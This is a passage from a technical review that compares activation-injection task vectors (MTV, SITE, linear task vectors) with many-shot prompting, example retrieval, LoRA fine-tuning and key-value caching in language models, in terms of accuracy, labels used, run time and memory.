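At equal prompt length, MTV is more accurate in every comparison. But it uses a hundred times as many examples, plus 100 more to choose the attention heads. Someone with 25 labelled photographs can run the prompt in the last row but not the matching MTV setup, which needs 2,600. The table is good evidence for using MTV when someone has thousands of labelled images and a model that can process only 25 at once.

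Accuracy with prompting rose at every step, although Huang and colleagues present the results as evidence of degradation. The gain per added example shrank from 1.7 points over the first four examples to 0.16 over the last five. They stopped at 25 examples, the most their graphics processor could handle. The images in those examples take 6,400 tokens, about three times the length of the mixed text-and-image sequences in Qwen-VL's training. A model trained on longer sequences might have gained more.

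Text examples are much shorter, so both methods can use 400 of them. Huang and colleagues made this comparison with Llama-3-8B on two simple tasks:

| | English to Spanish | Antonyms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples in the prompt | 65.2 | 56.0 |
| 400 examples in the prompt | 68.5 | 57.6 |
| MTV, 100 prompts of 4 examples | 76.7 | 61.7 |

This is the most direct test of whether averaged activations can replace a many-shot prompt, and MTV is more accurate by 8.2 and 4.1 points. MTV presumably needed further labelled examples to choose the heads. Adding those to the prompt would probably not have closed the gap, since going from 10 examples to 400 raised accuracy by only 3.3 and 1.6 points.

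The prompting scores look low, however. Park and colleagues tested ten-example prompts on tasks with the same names, using the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, and got 84.4% on English to Spanish and 69.9% on antonyms. Even a Gemma model with four billion weights reached 84.3% on the translation task. If the two groups used the same word lists, as seems likely, Park and colleagues' ten-example prompt scored almost 8 points higher than MTV did in its own tests. The difference between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 is unlikely to explain the 19-point gap between the two groups' ten-example scores. The cause may be the prompt format or the scoring, and until someone finds it, MTV's lead over the 400-example prompt is hard to trust.

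### SITE against ten examples and a hundred

Park and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of text tasks. The table includes SITE and some of the older methods they tested alongside it. The second column shows how many numbers each method trains or searches over per task.

| Method | Numbers learned | 57 short tasks | ANLI | MMLU-Pro | BIG-Bench Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
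| 10 examples in the prompt | none | 76.8 | 44.0 | 36.5 | 47.2 | 51.1 |
| Function vectors | none | 33.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 17.8 | 13.0 |
| Patched hidden state (Hendel and colleagues) | none | 59.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 42.0 | 41.5 |
| Implicit ICL (Li and colleagues) | 128 | 79.9 | 28.0 | 27.1 | 50.6 | 46.4 |
| MTV | 1,024 | 73.2 | 34.7 | 34.1 | 42.5 | 46.1 |
| SITE | 1,024 | 90.0 | 47.3 | 38.8 | 58.0 | 58.5 |

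MTV scores lower than the ten-example prompt on all four benchmarks, even though it averages activations from 50 prompts of ten examples each. This contradicts Huang and colleagues' text results, in which MTV beat a 400-example prompt. None of the older injection methods beats the ten-example prompt on average. Park and colleagues mostly kept each method's default settings, which may not suit these tasks. They had to adapt implicit ICL, for instance, because it was designed for classification.

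SITE is more accurate than the prompt on every benchmark, by an average of 7.5 points. Park and colleagues also compared SITE with a ten-example prompt on the 57 short tasks, using 12 models with 4 to 70 billion weights, and SITE's lead was between 10.2 and 14.3 points in every model. Across five prompt formats for Llama-3.1-8B, SITE's accuracy ranged from 89.0% to 91.2%, and the ten-example prompt's from 76.8% to 77.8%.

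With Llama-3.1-8B, SITE scores higher than prompting on 46 of the 57 tasks, ties on one and scores lower on ten. It wins all 28 tasks that ask the model to pick something out of the input. On the other 29, which require the model to produce something new, SITE leads by an average of 11.8 points, but that lead comes entirely from five tasks about the letters of a word, such as counting them or giving the last one as a capital. SITE averages 94% on these five tasks and prompting averages 26%. On the remaining 24, the two methods are level on average.

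| Task | 10 examples in the prompt | SITE |
|---|---|---|
| Next letter after a word's first, as a capital | 5.5 | 99.2 |
| Alphabetically first of five words | 21.1 | 89.7 |
| Middle one of five words | 33.5 | 91.4 |
| A person's occupation | 65.9 | 80.6 |
| English to Spanish | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| English to German | 76.1 | 68.6 |
| Common-sense questions | 72.4 | 63.5 |

Most of the rest of SITE's advantage on this benchmark comes from six tasks that involve picking a word from a list, either the middle one or the one that comes first or last alphabetically. These six tasks and the five letter tasks together account for three-quarters of the total advantage. An ordinary short prompt does as well or better on translation and on facts such as capital cities.

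The tasks that are hard for prompting have simple rules that are difficult to infer from a few examples. If a prompt shows five words and the answer is the middle one, the model has to infer that the answer depends on position rather than meaning. A user would normally state the rule, but the prompts in these tests contained only question-and-answer pairs. Adding a one-sentence instruction might have narrowed the accuracy gap considerably.

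Park and colleagues raised the number of examples in the prompt to 100 on four tasks. Prompting caught up with SITE on sorting news stories by topic (AG News) and on finding the name of an organisation in a sentence (CoNLL-2003). It gained little on picking the middle word of five or the alphabetically last of five, where SITE stayed well ahead.

Four tasks are too few to show how SITE compares with long prompts in general. The benchmark table uses ten examples throughout, so it compares injection only with a short prompt. A table with 100 or 400 examples in the prompt would be much more informative, especially for the short tasks, where that many would fit easily.

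### The labels that a prompt does not use

Injection also has the advantage of more labelled data in these comparisons. SITE can use several hundred labelled examples for one task, counting those in its 50 prompts and those for training and checking its weights, while a ten-example prompt uses only ten. Some of the datasets are too small to supply several hundred.

Some of SITE's accuracy may therefore come from training the weights, which is a small form of fine-tuning, rather than from the averaged activations. To separate the two effects, Park and colleagues replaced all the averages with random vectors and trained the weights as before. The random vectors contain no information about the task, so any improvement must come from the training.

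| | 57 short tasks | ANLI | MMLU-Pro | BIG-Bench Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples or injection | 9.9 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 16.4 | 11.1 |
| 10 examples in the prompt | 76.8 | 44.0 | 36.5 | 47.2 | 51.1 |
| Random vectors, trained weights | 82.9 | 40.8 | 34.4 | 50.5 | 52.1 |
| Averaged activations, trained weights (SITE) | 90.0 | 47.3 | 38.8 | 58.0 | 58.5 |

Random vectors match the ten-example prompt on average and give 86% of SITE's improvement over the bare question. They beat MTV, which injects real averages, on all four benchmarks. Averages from examples add another 6.4 points, a worthwhile but much smaller gain.

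It may seem odd that random vectors help at all. The formula for mixing shows how they can. Suppose that head $h$ in some layer has activation $z_h$, that its random vector is $r_h$, and that $W_h$ is the matrix that expands it to full width. Injection with weight $\alpha_h$ changes the layer's output by

$$\sum_h \alpha_h W_h (r_h - z_h)$$

The terms with $r_h$ add up to a fixed vector, which training can shape by choosing which random pieces to include. A layer with 32 heads allows over four billion combinations, so some will push the model in a useful direction. Park and colleagues favour this explanation and compare the method to training a model's bias terms, which are constants added inside its layers. A second explanation is that the terms with $z_h$ remove part of what the heads would have contributed, so training can also switch off heads that interfere with answering. The experiment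 doesn't show which effect is larger.

If several hundred labels are available and injection uses them well, it is reasonable to count that in its favor, since users want accurate answers and don't care which part of the method produces them. But the methods it is compared with should then get the same labels.

A user could also use extra labels to choose a prompt, for instance by drawing 32 different sets of ten examples, testing each on 100 labelled questions, and keeping the best. MTV does the same kind of search over heads. Choosing a prompt this way could well improve accuracy, which can depend heavily on which examples the prompt contains. Dikaios and colleagues found that in one-example prompts, changing only the example's label made a statistically significant difference for four of their five models. Neither MTV's nor SITE's evaluation includes a prompt selected this way.

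### Fine-tuning on the same labels

The other obvious use for several hundred labels is fine-tuning. Park and colleagues compared SITE with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap and popular form of it. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a correction made from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Park and colleagues gave $B$ eight columns and $A$ eight rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The total for the whole model is 3.4 million, compared with 1,024 for SITE.

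| Method | 57 short tasks | ANLI | MMLU-Pro | BIG-Bench Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SITE | 90.0 | 47.3 | 38.8 | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| LoRA | 86.8 | 45.8 | 41.0 | 60.4 | 58.5 |

SITE and LoRA have the same average score. SITE is ahead on the short tasks and slightly ahead on ANLI, while LoRA is more than 2 points ahead on each of the two benchmarks that require harder reasoning or expert knowledge. Park and colleagues suggest that activations from examples may not represent everything such tasks need.

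A version of LoRA that adapts more of the model, with settings tuned for each task, might beat SITE. The version tested changes only the matrices that produce queries and keys, which determine where each head attends. It doesn't change the matrices that determine what the heads pass on, or the feed-forward networks. Park and colleagues also used one low learning rate for every task, because higher rates sometimes made training unstable.

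However, SITE may need fewer labels. It trains so few numbers that it should be less likely to overfit, and 30 to 50 labels were generally enough. Park and colleagues do not report how LoRA performs with that few. This comparison would be worth running, because if SITE stayed accurate and LoRA did not, that would be a strong practical reason to prefer injection.

MTV was less accurate than fine-tuning on VizWiz. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same number of examples as MTV used, and it scored 62.0%, compared with 45.6% for MTV. (They call the model VILA, but the baseline scores are Qwen-VL's.) With 25-example prompts, MTV scored 56.4%, which is still lower than fine-tuning even though this version used about five times as many labels.

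Huang and colleagues report that fine-tuning the model only on VizWiz examples lowered its accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, from 58.6% to 25.1%, whereas MTV reached 62.0%. They conclude that fine-tuning makes the model overfit to one dataset and forget what it could do before. The comparison with MTV is uneven, however, because MTV's vector was made with OK-VQA examples. The matching test would be to inject the VizWiz vector while the model answers OK-VQA questions, and they do not report one.

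The fine-tuned model may also have learned to overuse certain answers rather than lost knowledge. A model that has learned from VizWiz to often respond "unanswerable" will do badly on OK-VQA, where every question has an answer. An injected VizWiz vector might cause the same problem. Users can avoid it by injecting the vector only for its own task or, with fine-tuning, by keeping the original weights and switching back to them for other tasks. LoRA makes switching easy because it stores its changes separately from the original weights.

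The comparisons so far look quite different once they include the number of labels on each side.

| Rival to injection | Labels for the rival | Labels for injection | Rival's accuracy | Injection's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25-example prompt, VizWiz | 25 | 2,600 | 49.8 | 56.4 (MTV) |
| 10-example prompt, four text benchmarks | 10 | up to several hundred | 51.1 | 58.5 (SITE) |
| 400-example prompt, English to Spanish | 400 | 400, plus some for choosing heads | 68.5 | 76.7 (MTV) |
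| LoRA, four text benchmarks | the training set | presumably the same training set | 58.5 | 58.5 (SITE) |
| Fine-tuning, VizWiz | as many as MTV | 500 | 62.0 | 45.6 (MTV) |

Injection was clearly more accurate where it used far more labels than the method it was compared with. Where fine-tuning used about as many labels, injection was level or well behind. Injection won with a nearly equal number of labels only against the 400-example prompt, and that baseline is suspiciously low. Ding and colleagues' result, that trained vectors beat both MTV and STV on image tasks, is consistent with this pattern.

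### Choosing examples for each question

All the prompts in these comparisons contain either a fixed set of examples or a random selection. A user with hundreds of labelled examples can do better by retrieving the ones most similar to each new question and putting only those in the prompt. For a message about a card stuck in a cash machine, the prompt would contain other messages about stuck cards, with their labels. Injecting an average doesn't allow this, because the average is the same for every question.

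A short prompt of retrieved examples can be slightly more accurate than a much longer prompt of random ones. On Banking77, Upasani and colleagues selected the most similar example from each of the 77 intents, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 83.4%. It scored 82.3% with 5,390 random examples, 70 times as many. Their best result came from the 77 most similar examples regardless of intent.

The advantage of retrieving similar examples depends on keeping the prompt short. When Upasani and colleagues retrieved 70 similar examples per intent instead of one, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 67.4%, far below the accuracy with random examples at that length. They suggest that similar examples become redundant in large numbers, while random ones keep adding variety.

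*AdapShot* describes a method that also chooses the number of examples for each question. It ranks the examples by how strongly the question attends to them, then adds them in steps until the model appears confident. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method beat the best fixed number of examples on all seven tasks, by 4 to 33 points. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it did so on one of three tasks.

A simpler form of retrieval gave mixed results in the same experiments. It used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. The table compares 256 examples retrieved with BM25 to the ordinary 256-example prompt, both apparently with the same Qwen model.

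| Task | 256 ordinary examples | 256 retrieved with BM25 | AdapShot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 45.0 | 45.6 | 64.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 56.0 | 37.9 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 30.9 | 41.8 | 46.5 |

Shared words are a poor guide to which examples will help with a physics question, and retrieval lowered accuracy on physics questions by 18 points. Retrieval can also fail because it selects long examples. In one experiment in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with retrieved ones cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. The retrieved examples came from harder problems and were much longer. Using fewer of them to match the original prompt length brought accuracy back to about 68.1%, so even at its best, retrieval did no better than random selection in this experiment.

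Retrieval is therefore a serious alternative to injection, though it may not be more accurate. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Park and colleagues report a comparison with it. Retrieval needs no training or access to the model's activations, so it also works with proprietary models. However, the user must keep all the examples and process some of them with every question, so retrieval offers only part of injection's savings.

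The missing experiment would give every method the same 500 labelled examples of a text task. One prompt would contain however many of them work best on held-out questions, and another would contain a few retrieved for each question. LoRA and SITE would train on all 500. Repeating this with 50 examples would test whether injection has an advantage when labels are scarce, which is where current evidence suggests an advantage is most likely.

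## When does injection save time and memory?

Even where injection is no more accurate than a long prompt, it may still be cheaper. It has a one-off cost, for averaging the activations and choosing the heads, and then a cost for each question. A prompt with examples needs almost no preparation, but the examples add to the cost of every question. If preparation costs $F$ and one question costs $c_{\mathrm{inj}}$ with injection and $c_{\mathrm{prompt}}$ with the examples in the prompt, injection breaks even after

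$$n = \frac{F}{c_{\mathrm{prompt}} - c_{\mathrm{inj}}}$$

questions. If $c_{\mathrm{inj}}$ is not the smaller of the two, it never does.

### The size of a task vector

Injection's clearest advantage is storage. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, and each head's activation has 128 entries, so a full set of means is 32 × 32 × 128 = 131,072 numbers. At 32 bits each, they take about 0.5 MB, the figure Park and colleagues give for SITE. The 1,024 head weights add 4 KB.

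The examples take far more room in the key-value cache. In this model, each group of four heads shares one set of keys and values (grouped-query attention), so each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token. Each token therefore adds 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers to the cache, or 0.125 MB at 16 bits. All the means together take as much memory as the cache for four prompt tokens, fewer tokens than one short example contains.

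In *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) put the cache at 3.7 GB for a 30,000-token prompt and 11.1 GB for a 90,000-token prompt. The 3.7 GB cache is about 7,500 times the size of the task vector. A set of LoRA corrections takes about 10 MB.

### Break-even on a text task

Park and colleagues timed several methods with Llama-3.1-8B on AG News, the news-sorting task. The first three columns below give each method's total run time in minutes, including preparation. Each method's three totals lie on a straight line, so we can work out a fixed time and an added time per question.

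| Method | 1,000 questions | 5,000 | 10,000 | Fixed cost (minutes) | Seconds per question | Break-even against 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 15.7 | 78.3 | 156.7 | 0 | 0.94 | – |
| 10 examples in the prompt | 24.8 | 124.2 | 248.4 | 0 | 1.49 | – |
| SITE | 22.0 | 88.6 | 172.0 | 5.3 | 1.00 | about 650 |
| Implicit ICL | 29.9 | 96.1 | 178.7 | 13.4 | 0.99 | about 1,600 |
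| Function vectors | 269.8 | 332.7 | 411.2 | 254 | 0.94 | about 28,000 |
| MTV, original code | 41.9 | 169.4 | 328.8 | 10.0 | 1.91 | never |

SITE takes 150 minutes longer to answer 10,000 questions than 1,000, or one second per extra question. At that rate, 1,000 questions take 1,000 seconds, which leaves 5.3 minutes of the 1,000-question total. This matches the preparation time that Park and colleagues report separately. SITE saves 0.49 seconds per question compared with the ten-example prompt, so it makes up for its preparation time after about 650 questions.

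Preparing function vectors takes more than four hours because the method tests attention heads one at a time over many prompts. But Todd and colleagues chose one set of heads for all their tasks. If one search were used for 57 tasks, it would take about 4.5 minutes per task, and injection would make up for that time after roughly 500 questions per task.

MTV never saves time overall here because it takes longer per question than putting ten examples in the prompt. Park and colleagues attribute this to an inefficient loop in the original code, not to the method. After they optimised the code, MTV took only slightly longer than SITE. If MTV took as long per question as SITE, it would make up for its fixed ten minutes after about 1,200 questions.

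The ten-example prompt is also quick to process, because its examples add only 0.55 seconds to the time for a question alone. If the added time grew in proportion to the number of examples, a 100-example prompt would take about 6.4 seconds, and SITE would break even after only about 60 questions.

SITE saves almost no time compared with fine-tuning. LoRA took 6.2 minutes to train and 16.5 minutes to answer 1,000 questions, while SITE took 5.3 and 16.7. Anyone with room for 10 MB per task would have to choose between them by other criteria, such as accuracy or the number of labels needed.

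### Timings on image tasks

Huang and colleagues measured run time and peak memory for VILA-1.5-8B on VizWiz.

| | No examples | 4 in prompt | 8 in prompt | 16 in prompt | MTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per 100 runs | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Peak GPU memory (GB) | 17.4 | 18.3 | 19.0 | 20.6 | 19.8 |

MTV was faster than even the four-example prompt. Huang and colleagues expect it to take as long as a bare question once preparation is over, but it took 1.9 minutes, about 70% longer than the bare question's 1.1 minutes. They don't make clear whether the 1.9 minutes includes some of the preparation. The slow loop that Park and colleagues found could also explain the difference, since MTV took about twice as long as a bare question in their test.

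The memory saving is modest. MTV's peak memory use falls between those of the eight-example and 16-example prompts. The peak comes during preparation, and afterwards MTV should need no more memory than a question with no examples. Most of the 17.4 GB is the model's eight billion weights, which take 16 GB at 16 bits each.

These figures leave out the search for heads, which is the slowest part of MTV. Ma and colleagues report that the search takes 6,000 seconds on VizWiz, compared with 88 seconds for STV. Most of the difference comes from the number of model runs. MTV's search needs 3,200, while STV's ranking needs two per question, or 200 for 100 questions.

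However, the 88 seconds may not cover all of STV's preparation. Ma and colleagues label it as the time to search for locations, and STV then has to choose what to inject, a step MTV doesn't have. A fair comparison would time both methods from the first labelled example to the first answer.

Combining the two papers' figures gives a rough estimate of how many questions it takes to recover the time spent on the search. MTV saves 0.8 minutes per 100 questions over a four-example prompt, or 0.48 seconds per question, so recovering the time takes about 12,500 questions for a 6,000-second search and about 180 for an 88-second one. The measurements come from different models and processors, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful. Reusing one task's heads for similar tasks, as Huang and colleagues propose, would spread the search time over more questions.

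Injection compares better with prompting as image prompts get longer. Ma and colleagues report that prompting with up to 32 examples increased computation by as much as 25 times and run time by as much as eight times, while STV stayed close to the computation and run time of a question without examples. Run time grows more slowly than computation because a graphics processor handles the prompt's tokens in parallel. With 64 examples in the prompt, the model ran out of memory.

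### Long prompts with a stored cache

The timings above apparently come from models that reprocessed the examples for every question, which is often unnecessary. A token attends only to earlier tokens, so if the examples come first in the prompt, their keys and values are the same whatever question follows. The software can compute them once, store them, and load them for each new question.

Xiao and colleagues measured how much this saves on tasks such as sorting customers' messages by intent, using 30,000-token prompts that held around 1,000 examples. They compared four approaches, including their own, DBSA, which caches examples in blocks of 50 and retrieves the 30% of blocks most relevant to each question.

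| Method | Set-up time, Llama-3.1-8B | Questions per second, Llama-3.1-8B | Questions per second, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved examples, no cache | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| All examples, cached | 10 seconds | 11.6 | 1.5 |
| DBSA | 6 seconds | 12.8 | 3.4 |
| Fine-tuned model, no examples | over 20 minutes | 15.8 | 6.6 |

Llama-3.1-8B answered 11.6 questions per second with a cached prompt of 1,000 examples and 15.8 with no examples. The difference is only 0.023 seconds per question, which leaves little time for injection to save. If injection ran as fast as the fine-tuned model and needed SITE's 5.3 minutes of preparation, it would break even with the cached prompt after about 13,500 questions, compared with 650 against an uncached prompt of only ten examples.

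Even this estimate assumes that injection itself takes no time. In Park and colleagues' test, SITE took 0.06 seconds longer per question than the bare prompt. An overhead that large would exceed the saving, so injection would remain slower overall no matter how many questions were asked.

The result is very different for the older Llama-2-7B. Its attention heads don't share keys and values, so its cache is four times as large per token, and running it with the cached prompt was less than a quarter as fast as running the fine-tuned model. On the same assumptions, injection would break even after about 600 questions. The original MTV experiments used Qwen-VL, a model of the same generation, so part of their case for injection may depend on a design that newer models have abandoned.

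### The costs that a cache does not remove

With a cache, the model doesn't have to process the examples again, but it still attends to them. For every token of the answer, each layer has to read the examples' stored keys and values, so the work grows with both the number of examples and the length of the answer. Injection avoids this work by replacing the examples with averaged activations.

The processor also needs quick access to the cache. In *MILO*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) consider the case where the cache doesn't fit in the graphics processor's memory and the software has to fetch it from ordinary memory for each question. The connection in their test machine can carry at most about 32 GB per second, so moving a 3.7 GB cache would take at least about 0.12 seconds. That is longer than the 0.086 seconds Xiao and colleagues needed to answer a question with the cache already in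 place. Slow loading may also explain why caching the examples saved little time on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *MAPLE* (2025).

Storage becomes the main concern when there are many tasks. Caches for 1,000 tasks with 30,000-token prompts would take 3.7 TB, while LoRA would take about 10 GB and task vectors 0.5 GB. But Xiao and colleagues point out that one can delete a cache and recompute it when needed, which takes ten seconds. Recomputing the cache and answering 100 questions would take about 19 seconds, far less than SITE's preparation alone. Task vectors make more sense for a large collection of tasks that each receive thousands of questions.

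An ordinary cache also requires the same examples for every question, which rules out retrieving the most similar ones. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) works around this by keeping a large fixed set in the cache and adding a few similar examples for each question. This method matched or exceeded the accuracy of the best selection method it was compared with, using as little as a tenth of the computation.

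*AdapShot* instead caches each example separately and joins the relevant ones for each question. Each example is processed as if it came first in the prompt, so its keys encode the wrong positions when it is placed later. Rotating the keys corrects this without running the model again. Without the correction, accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 64.9% to 45.6%.

With Qwen2.5-7B, *AdapShot* was on average 3.2 times as fast as a 256-example prompt and 5.3 times as fast as a 512-example one. The cache cut run time by only 2.5% to 10.7%, so most of the speedup must come from using fewer examples. On the arithmetic problems, one run took 17.5 seconds even with the cache, presumably because the model wrote out its reasoning. Caching and injection shorten prompt processing, which saves little when the model spends most of its time writing the answer.

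Methods that select examples for each question must still store the whole set, as *Compressing Many-Shots in In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. Plain caching does not extend the context length, so it would not let Qwen-VL use 400 images at once.

### Compressing the cache

Compression is a compromise between keeping every example and keeping only an average. Many examples of one task produce similar keys and values, so Zhao and colleagues store them in compressed form. For a block of $B$ tokens, one head's keys form a $B \times d$ table, where $d$ is the number of entries per key. They approximate it by the product of a $B \times r$ table and an $r \times d$ table, which together hold $r(B+d)$ numbers. With 2,000 tokens, 128 entries per key and $r = 60$, the total falls from 256,000 to about 128,000. Blocks with less repetition get a larger $r$.

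The method was tested with 512 examples on six text tasks. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, including versions that also store each number with fewer bits.

| Cache | Reduction in size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | none | 75.3 |
| Compressed | 2 times | 72.5 |
| Compressed, 8-bit numbers | 4 times | 71.2 |
| Compressed, KIVI (a 2-bit format) | 5.3 times | 70.1 |

The accuracy lost by halving the cache depends on the task, though Zhao and colleagues call the loss negligible. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points on Banking77, the customer messages, and by 5.2 points on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. When the cache was in ordinary memory, compression made the model 1.6 times as fast on average. For a 30,000-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, a 5.3-fold reduction would still leave a cache of about 0.7 GB, some 1,400 times the size of a task vector.

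For images, *Task-Aware Structured Memory for Dynamic Multi-modal In-Context Learning* (Chen, Chen and Shao, 2026) uses a task vector to decide which cached tokens to keep. The vector is the mean activation over answers minus the mean over questions, and each token's score depends partly on how well its key aligns with this vector. The method then merges low-scoring tokens into similar ones nearby in the image. It also keeps a larger store in ordinary memory and can fetch details from it when they are needed to answer a question.

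With 200 labelled photographs, this cut the context from 16,264 tokens to 3,485, and Qwen2-VL's accuracy rose from 62.6% to 65.0%. If that result holds up, a user can discard nearly four-fifths of the cached tokens without losing accuracy, and the model can still attend to individual examples, which an injected average doesn't allow.

Their memory measurements are less convincing. They report a total of 6.5 GB for a 2,000-token context, although seven billion 16-bit weights alone take 14 GB. They also report a decoding speed for the uncompressed prompt at 32,000 tokens, where they say it ran out of memory.

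Compression is also harder to deploy than these results suggest. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) notes that popular serving software such as vLLM and SGLang has largely not adopted it. Many methods discard different tokens in different heads, so the software can't simply shorten the cache. It has to keep the discarded positions and ignore them, which loses the savings in memory and time.

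### Access to the model

Injection requires access to a model's activations, so it can't be used on proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. It also can't be used on an open model accessed through a hosted service, unless the provider adds support for injection.

Commercial services offer caching. In *RoboICL* (2026), which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to control a robot, the provider reported that 92.4% of 122.5 million input tokens came from the cache. Many of these cached tokens were material repeated from earlier steps of the same episode, not worked examples. Customers can use caching to reuse a long prompt on such a model, but they have no way to inject a vector.

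## Does the injected vector act on the model as the examples do?

Equal accuracy doesn't show that an injected vector has the same effect on a model as examples in its prompt. If the model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly either way, the two sets of correct answers could have as few as 60 questions in common. Even if all the answers matched, the model might be confident in one case and close to guessing in the other. To show that the effects are the same, researchers have to compare the model's outputs question by question, or look at what happens inside it.

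### Comparing probabilities instead of accuracy

Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers. They study text classification, where the answer is one of a few labels. For each question $x$, they compute the probability of every label $c$ twice, once with the examples in the prompt ($P_{\mathrm{icl}}$) and once with an injected vector and no examples ($P_{\mathrm{tv}}$). They rescale each set of probabilities to sum to one. The next-token divergence is then

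$$d_{\mathrm{NTP}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_c P_{\mathrm{icl}}(c \mid x)\,\log\frac{P_{\mathrm{icl}}(c \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{tv}}(c \mid x)}\right]$$

It is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree on every question. Computing it doesn't require the right answers.

Suppose a question has two possible labels. The prompt with examples gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the injection gives them 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.365 − 0.139, which is about 0.23. The table shows this case and some others.

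| With examples | With injection | Same answer? | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 90% / 10% | yes | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 99% / 1% | yes | 0.14 |
| 90% / 10% | 60% / 40% | yes | 0.23 |
| 90% / 10% | 40% / 60% | no | 0.55 |
| 55% / 45% | 45% / 55% | no | 0.02 |

In the last row the answers differ but the divergence is tiny, because the model was almost undecided both times.

Kwon and colleagues measured the divergence for four injection methods, including function vectors and the patched hidden state of Hendel and colleagues. They used two models and four classification tasks, and made each vector from 20 different random sets of 30 examples. Vectors with a lower divergence consistently gave higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were stronger than −0.6. A correlation of −0.6 means divergence accounts for about 36% of the variation in accuracy, so it is a useful but incomplete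 guide to which vectors will work.

The measure has two weaknesses. It treats the prompted model as the standard, so a method that corrects the prompted model's mistakes gets a worse score. It also ignores how likely the model is to give one of the labels at all. If the labels' combined probability is 95% with examples and 5% with injection, the divergence is still zero as long as the split between the labels is the same. Much of injection's benefit in earlier experiments seemed to come from getting the model to answer in the right form, which this measure can't detect.

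### An injection that depends on the question

Kwon and colleagues then designed a method to reduce the divergence, which they call the linear task vector. It works on the last token's hidden state after the final layer. Let $h_{\mathrm{zs}}(x)$ be that state for a bare question and $h_{\mathrm{icl}}(x)$ the state for the same question with examples in front of it. The examples have changed the state by the difference between the two. Kwon and colleagues fit a matrix $W$ that predicts this change from the bare question's state:

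$$W^\star = \arg\min_W \sum_{j=1}^{N}\big\lVert h_{\mathrm{icl}}(x_j) - h_{\mathrm{zs}}(x_j) - W h_{\mathrm{zs}}(x_j)\big\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2$$

This is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty, $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$, that keeps the entries of $W$ small. The penalty matters because the fit uses only 256 questions, while each hidden state in an eight-billion-weight Llama model has 4,096 entries. Solving one system of linear equations gives $W^\star$, without gradient descent or labels for the questions. The model then processes each new question without examples, and the software adds $W^\star h_{\mathrm{zs}}(x)$ to the final state.

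Computing the change from each question's hidden state can work where injecting an average change fails. Suppose that hidden states have one entry, and that question A has the state 2, which the examples raise by 1, while question B has the state −2, which the examples lower by 1. The average change is zero, so injecting it does nothing. Multiplying each state by 0.5 gives the right changes, 1 for A and −1 for B.

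The table shows mean accuracy on eight classification tasks, with 30 examples. The third column gives the result of the best of four older injection methods for each model.

| Model | No examples | Best older method | Linear task vector | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.4 | 68.3 | 71.2 | 75.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 59.2 | 70.2 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 70.8 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
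| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2 | 69.8 | 77.6 | 84.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 69.7 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 85.8 |

Kwon and colleagues report an average improvement of 9.2%, but that is the gain in percentage points for Llama-2-13B, averaged over the eight tasks. The mean gain over all five models is 5.7 points. The older methods also ran without gradient training, which put implicit ICL at a disadvantage because its mixing weights are meant to be trained. With trained weights, implicit ICL beat the linear task vector on both Llama 2 models and lost to it on the other three.

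Kwon and colleagues tested averaging more directly on Llama-3.1-8B by adding the mean change over the 256 questions to the final state of every new question. Accuracy fell from 63.5% with no injection to 55.7%. The linear map reached 75.2%, and a small neural network in its place reached 77.7%. The divergence was 0.69 for the fixed vector, 0.15 for the linear map and 0.13 for the network.

A fixed vector can do the least at the final layer, however. Only the matrix that turns the state into scores follows that layer, so the vector adds the same amount to a label's score on every question. This can correct a general preference for one label, but it can't help the model tell one question from another. A vector injected halfway through the model can do more, because the remaining layers combine it with the question. The patched hidden state of Hendel and colleagues is also a fixed vector, and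 it scored 70.8% on these tasks when injected at the best layer. Examples in the prompt add 19 points to this model's accuracy, of which the patched vector recovers 7 and the linear map 12. The comparison did not include MTV or SITE.

The linear task vector is also much larger than an ordinary task vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, $W^\star$ has 16.8 million entries. Because only 256 questions determine $W^\star$, it factors into two thin matrices with 2.1 million entries in total, which is still 16 times as many numbers as in the mean activations of all the model's heads.

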